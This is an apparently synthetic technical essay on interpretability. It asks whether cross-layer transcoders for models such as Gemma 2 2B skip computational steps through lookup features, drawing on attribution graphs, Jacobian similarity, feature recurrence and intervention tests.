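For Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer model from Google, Lange and colleagues compared attribution graphs from a published CLT and published PLTs. The prompts were an equal mix of memorised passages, hand-written prompts and sentences from the internet. The write-up gives their number as 60 in the text and 45 in a figure caption. For each graph, the researchers added up the positive edges that start from features in layers 0 to $n$ and divided by the total for all layers:

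$$C(n) = \frac{\sum_{\ell \le n} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}{\sum_{\ell} \sum_{e \in E_\ell} w_e}$$

Here $E_\ell$ is the set of positive edges from features in layer $\ell$, and $w_e$ is the weight of edge $e$. $C(n)$ rose roughly evenly from the first layer to the last with the PLTs, whereas nearly all the attribution came from layers 0 and 1 with the CLT.

This result is more extreme than the one for GPT-2 Small but less controlled, because different groups trained the two sets of transcoders with different settings. The attention patterns in these graphs are also frozen at their values from the original model, which may have needed many layers to compute them. The graphs leave out that computation, even though the effects of early features can depend on it, so the result doesn't mean that two layers of processing are enough to predict the next word.

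### Two accounts of the MIT licence

Lange and colleagues also traced how Gemma 2 2B completes the MIT licence, a standard text attached to much open-source software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell".

The PLT graph has two important groups of late features at the word "or". One group promotes any form of "sell", such as "sold" or "sale". The other is active on lists of present-tense verbs and promotes present-tense verbs in general, including "edit" and "bake". Together they raise the probability of "sell" to nearly 100%. According to this graph, the model mostly uses general knowledge of language and adds a few memorised details about the licence.

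The CLT graph also has features that promote "sell", and one that is active on the commas in this list of verbs. But these connect mainly to features in layers 0 and 1 that recognise single tokens or are active on almost any text. The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features. Anyone who read only this graph would conclude that the model had memorised the passage and did not use grammar.

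Tests on new prompts suggest that the verb-list features are real. The researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts without them. The features were active at the expected place in 11 of the 20 lists and in none of the controls. By a hand calculation, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times if the features had nothing to do with verb lists. But the features were not active at the expected place in the other nine lists, so "present-tense verb list" is at best a rough description of what activates them.

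In the other test, the researchers steered the features with a strength of −0.7, and the model predicted "selling" instead of "sell". The same intervention on a licence they had invented shifted the predictions towards words like "publishing" and "licensing". They argue that a CLT could reasonably absorb the verb-list step into a feature for the MIT licence only if the step occurred nowhere else, and these tests show it does occur elsewhere.

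Steering shows that the features can change the form of the verb, but not that the model needs them to complete the licence. If −0.7 is a multiplier on the features' activations, the researchers also pushed those activations to negative values, which never occur in normal use. In Bal's tests on autoencoders, pushing a feature in this way had a strong effect even though the feature played no part in the normal computation. Setting the verb-list features to zero would be a fairer test of whether the model needs them.

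Lange and colleagues concede that the CLT may be right here. The model may complete the licence from memory, in which case the intermediate structure exists only in the PLTs. This is a serious possibility, because the absolute-value network showed that PLTs can learn features the original network lacks. The example is also a single passage, from researchers who had already noticed that their PLT results often failed to replicate with CLTs, so it can't show how common such disagreements are. In their conference abstract, they call the evidence from language models "preliminary".

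The CLT may instead be too sparse to have learned the verb-list features at all. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes a published CLT for Gemma 2 2B, probably the same one, with 16,384 features per layer. At a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, only about nine features were active on an average token. Tracing the invented licence with the CLT would help to distinguish this explanation from a shortcut. If verb-list features appear in that graph but not in the one for the MIT licence, the CLT has probably taken a shortcut for the familiar text. If they are missing from both, limited capacity is at least as likely.

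### How well published transcoders match their models

Another way to look for the toy failures is to measure how transcoders relate to the layers they replace, as Shabalin and Piotrowski did for 13 published transcoders on models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Neuron features make up a small part of most dictionaries, but in late layers they often account for about half of all activations.

The similarity of about 0.3 between the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP in Gemma 3 4B came almost entirely from features that match a neuron. The similarity hardly changed when Shabalin and Piotrowski counted only these features, but it was only about 0.05 when they counted only the others. Results were similar for five other transcoders on Gemma models, where the features that match no neuron reached a similarity of around 0.1 in most layers.

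The limit on the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian explains only part of the gap. The researchers kept only the most active neurons of the original MLP, using the same number of neurons as the transcoder had active features. In late layers, this gave a similarity 0.1 to 0.2 higher than the transcoder's. The transcoders could therefore match the MLP's response to small changes better without using more active units.

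The low similarity of the remaining features does not specifically indicate false memorisation. In a hand calculation for Olah's repeated point (1, 1, 1), the datapoint feature and each of the three true features individually have a similarity of 0.58 with the network's Jacobian. The true features reach 1 only when combined. Scoring features one at a time therefore can't distinguish a memorised datapoint from a true feature. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that they tested only this kind of local response and did not intervene on the features.

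They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. A feature counted as recurring if its encoder and decoder each had a similarity above 0.7 to those of a single feature in the other run. The table shows the results for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 64 active features per token.

| Features in the transcoder | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Share of activations from recurring features |
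|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

In the largest transcoder, only about 2% of the features recurred across runs, so a circuit drawn from one of these transcoders could consist mostly of features that another run would not produce.

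The result depends on the type of transcoder. The ones in the table use TopK. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features, trained with the kind of tanh penalty Anthropic uses for CLTs, had 67,000 recurring features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features recurred without matching a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski don't explain what these are. They could be real features that the model stores in superposition, but recurrence alone doesn't prove this, because independent runs may well learn the same wrong features if the training objective favours a wrong solution, as it does in the toy networks.

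The starting weights seem to matter a great deal. When the researchers started each encoder close to the direction of some neuron, 92% of the features in one transcoder ended with an encoder similarity above 0.5 to a neuron, compared with 11% after an ordinary random start. Training also reached the same loss faster. So very different dictionaries can fit the same layer about equally well, and researchers can't use the loss to choose between them. This supports the general lesson of the toy tests, but it doesn't show that any particular step is missing.

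### Features that write to many layers

Only one of these measurements concerns CLTs directly. For a feature that reads at layer $\ell$, Shabalin and Piotrowski calculated how much of its writing goes to later layers:

$$\text{CLDR} = \frac{\sum_{\ell' > \ell} \|W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell' \ge \ell} \|W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell \to \ell'}\|^2}$$

The cross-layer decoder ratio is 0 for a feature that writes only to its own layer, and 0.8 for a feature that writes equally strongly to its own layer and four later ones.

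In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, measured at four layers of each, features with higher ratios had encoders that matched the nearest neuron less well, with correlations from −0.59 to −0.93. Most features without a matching neuron had a ratio above 0.8. Late layers also had a separate group of well-matched features with ratios around 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski think this suggests that the cross-layer connections are unfaithful, though they call the finding preliminary. Cross-layer superposition would also produce the same correlation. If neurons in several layers jointly compute a feature, a CLT feature that represents it correctly should write to all those layers and need not resemble any one neuron.

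The correlation doesn't clearly follow from the Boolean network either. By a hand calculation, all 12 features in the skipping table have an encoder similarity of 0.71 to their nearest neuron. Eight have a ratio of 0, and the four that write the answer have a ratio of 1/3. Skipping and poor alignment would be correlated only in a CLT that had learned some features that match real neurons and some lookup features that skip steps.

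The length of a feature's decoder vectors can also be a misleading measure of its reach. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that crosscoders' weights were spread evenly over the layers, while their features depended on only about two layers on average. Measures based on the length of the weights did not detect this at all. CLTs are built differently and may not share the problem, but a high ratio does not guarantee that writing to later layers has much effect.

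### How quickly a lookup table grows

The best argument against carrying the toy results over to large models is that the Boolean network has only 16 possible inputs. A CLT with 32 features per layer could give each input its own feature, while a language model encounters far more distinct inputs than any dictionary could store. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that lookup tables may be infeasible in larger settings, which would force a CLT to learn the intermediate steps.

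We can calculate how the table grows for a network that computes $n$ XORs on separate pairs of inputs and then checks whether all of them are true. The network needs two neurons for each XOR and one for the final answer, or $2n + 1$ in total. Of the $4^n$ possible inputs, $2^n$ make every XOR false and need no feature, so a table with one feature for each remaining input has $4^n - 2^n$ features. This calculation, which is not from Lange and colleagues, assumes that all inputs are equally common and that the transcoder has no biases.

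| Number of XORs | Features in the true circuit | Features in the table | Average active, true circuit | Average active, table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 12 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 11 | 992 | 2.53 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 17 | 65,280 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The CLT that *CLT-Forge* trained on Llama 3.2 1B has 65,536 features per layer. The table for eight XORs would almost fill its first layer, and the table for nine wouldn't fit. A language model has to handle many such computations at once, so complete tables are impossible for all but the simplest of them.

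The table also shows why the problem doesn't simply disappear with size. The saving in active features grows with the number of XORs, from 0.5 to about 3, so the incentive to use a lookup table gets stronger as the lookup table becomes harder to fit. A CLT might instead use partial lookup tables. For eight XORs, it could memorise each of four pairs separately, using 4 × 12 = 48 first-layer features. On average, three of these would be active, compared with four in the true first layer. The CLT would misrepresent the individual XORs but would still need a second step to combine the pairs.

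A CLT can also skip a step more compactly than with one-input features. The CLT that Lange and colleagues examined used eight features instead of 12, because some were active on several inputs and cancelled one another's errors. How the size of such mixed solutions grows with the number of XORs is unknown, so the numbers above apply only to the simplest kind of table.

### Frequent phrases

The argument from table size holds only if a CLT must memorise everything or nothing. Some inputs are much more common than others in natural text, so a CLT could memorise a few common ones and represent the rest properly, much as the transcoder for the absolute-value network did with its repeated point.

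In the network with eight XORs, suppose a single input that makes all of them true accounts for 1% of the training data. The true circuit has nine active features on that input, and replacing them with one lookup feature would lower the average number of active features by 0.08. The complete table lowers the average by about 3 but needs more than 65,000 features, so the reduction from the common input's feature is over a thousand times the table's reduction per feature. Errors on other inputs would offset some of the benefit, as with the datapoint feature.

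PLTs have a similar incentive. In this example, a PLT could replace the eight active features in its first layer with a single feature, but it would still need another in the second layer. A CLT would have a larger advantage in a deep model, where a single early feature could in principle replace features in dozens of layers.

If the toy results carry over to large models, a CLT should be least faithful on stock phrases and texts that recur word for word, and more faithful on unusual sentences that need the same steps. The licence example fits this prediction, since the MIT licence appears in many software projects. But Lange mentioned in a reply to a reader that CLTs fail on memorised sequences. The researchers had expected these to be the simplest case and could not explain the failure. A CLT full of lookup features for common passages should do well on those passages. If it does badly,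 its graph for the licence may be unreliable for a reason other than lookup features.

A direct test would vary how often a phrase appears in the CLT's training data while leaving the language model unchanged, as Olah did with his repeated point. Researchers could add an invented licence to the data at several frequencies and train a separate CLT at each one, all on the same small language model. The language model itself should not be trained on the licence, because it might start to memorise the text, which would change the computation being tested.

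### Which toy conditions hold in language models

The toy failures depend on several conditions, and only some of them clearly apply to the CLTs that researchers use.

| Condition in the toy tests | CLTs for language models |
|---|---|
| Writing to more layers adds little to the penalty | true for CLTs trained with Anthropic's penalty |
| The dictionary has room for lookup features | true for some common inputs, not for all combinations |
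| Some inputs recur exactly | plausible for stock phrases, not measured |
| Everything a later step needs is already at the token | true for some steps, share not measured |
| Each value has its own dimension | false |
| The transcoder reconstructs the layers perfectly | false |

The Boolean network has no superposition, and adding it could make skipping either more or less likely. In a language model, overlapping features interfere with one another, so an intermediate result reaches the next layer with some noise. A lookup feature that writes the clean answer would miss the effects of this noise and have a higher reconstruction error, which should make skipping less likely. But a feature that reads the intermediate result is exposed to the same noise, while an early feature avoids it, which could make skipping more likely. Shi and colleagues distinguish between storing features in superposition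 and computing new ones from them, which can require a wider network. The known-answer tests of CLTs have not covered either case.

Attention should limit how many steps a CLT can skip, since its features can't use information that a head brings in at a later layer. Language models use attention in every layer, so this may prevent a CLT from skipping many of their steps, but it could still skip others. In the greater-than task, for example, four successive MLPs at the last token depend on one another, so a CLT could skip some of their steps, although at least one head brings in the start year as late as layer 9. Nobody has estimated what share of a model's steps a CLT could skip.

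A CLT's failures are harder to explain when its reconstruction is imperfect. The Boolean CLT reproduced every output, so its wrong circuit had to be a different way of computing the same outputs. *CLT-Forge* reports that CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs. An intermediate feature may be missing from such a CLT because an earlier feature produces its effects instead, or because it belongs to the part of the MLP outputs that the CLT fails to reproduce. Checking whether the later layer's output is still accurate on the prompt in question would help distinguish these two causes.

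### Interventions on the original model

Correlations between features and neurons can't establish whether a model uses a step. Šekrst and Geld regard an attribution graph as a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the original model. *DifFRACT* likewise argues that testing a graph within the local replacement model is not enough, because the results agree with the graph by construction.

*DifFRACT* switched off single features in its original image model and compared the effects on other features with the graph's predictions. It reports agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found for CLTs on a language model, though the two tests were not identical. Its transcoders were PLTs, so the result provides little evidence about skipped steps.

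Even with a CLT, this kind of test can miss skipped steps, because it removes only features that the CLT has learned. In the skipping table for the Boolean network, one feature writes both intermediate values and the answer on the input (1, −1, −1, 1). If a researcher subtracts the feature's two intermediate values from the first MLP's output, the second MLP receives zeros and its output falls from 1 to 0. The graph also predicts that the answer will disappear without this feature, so it passes the test. But the answer disappeared because the second MLP lost its inputs, and the graph leaves out that step.

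Redundancy causes a further problem in large CLTs. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) looked for the features that matter to a model's behaviour by switching them off one at a time. Most had no effect; on average, only about 185 did for Gemma 2 2B and about 255 for Llama 3.2 1B. A feature with no effect might be irrelevant, or other features might compensate for its loss, so switching features off one at a time can't show which steps a CLT relies on.

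A test for skipped steps has to change an intermediate result that researchers identified without the CLT, as in the tests proposed earlier for addition and greater-than. If they don't know which neurons carry that result, they could use a direction found by training a simple classifier on the model's activations. The replacement model would have to run without error terms, because these would restore the original outputs. No published study appears to have done this in a language model.
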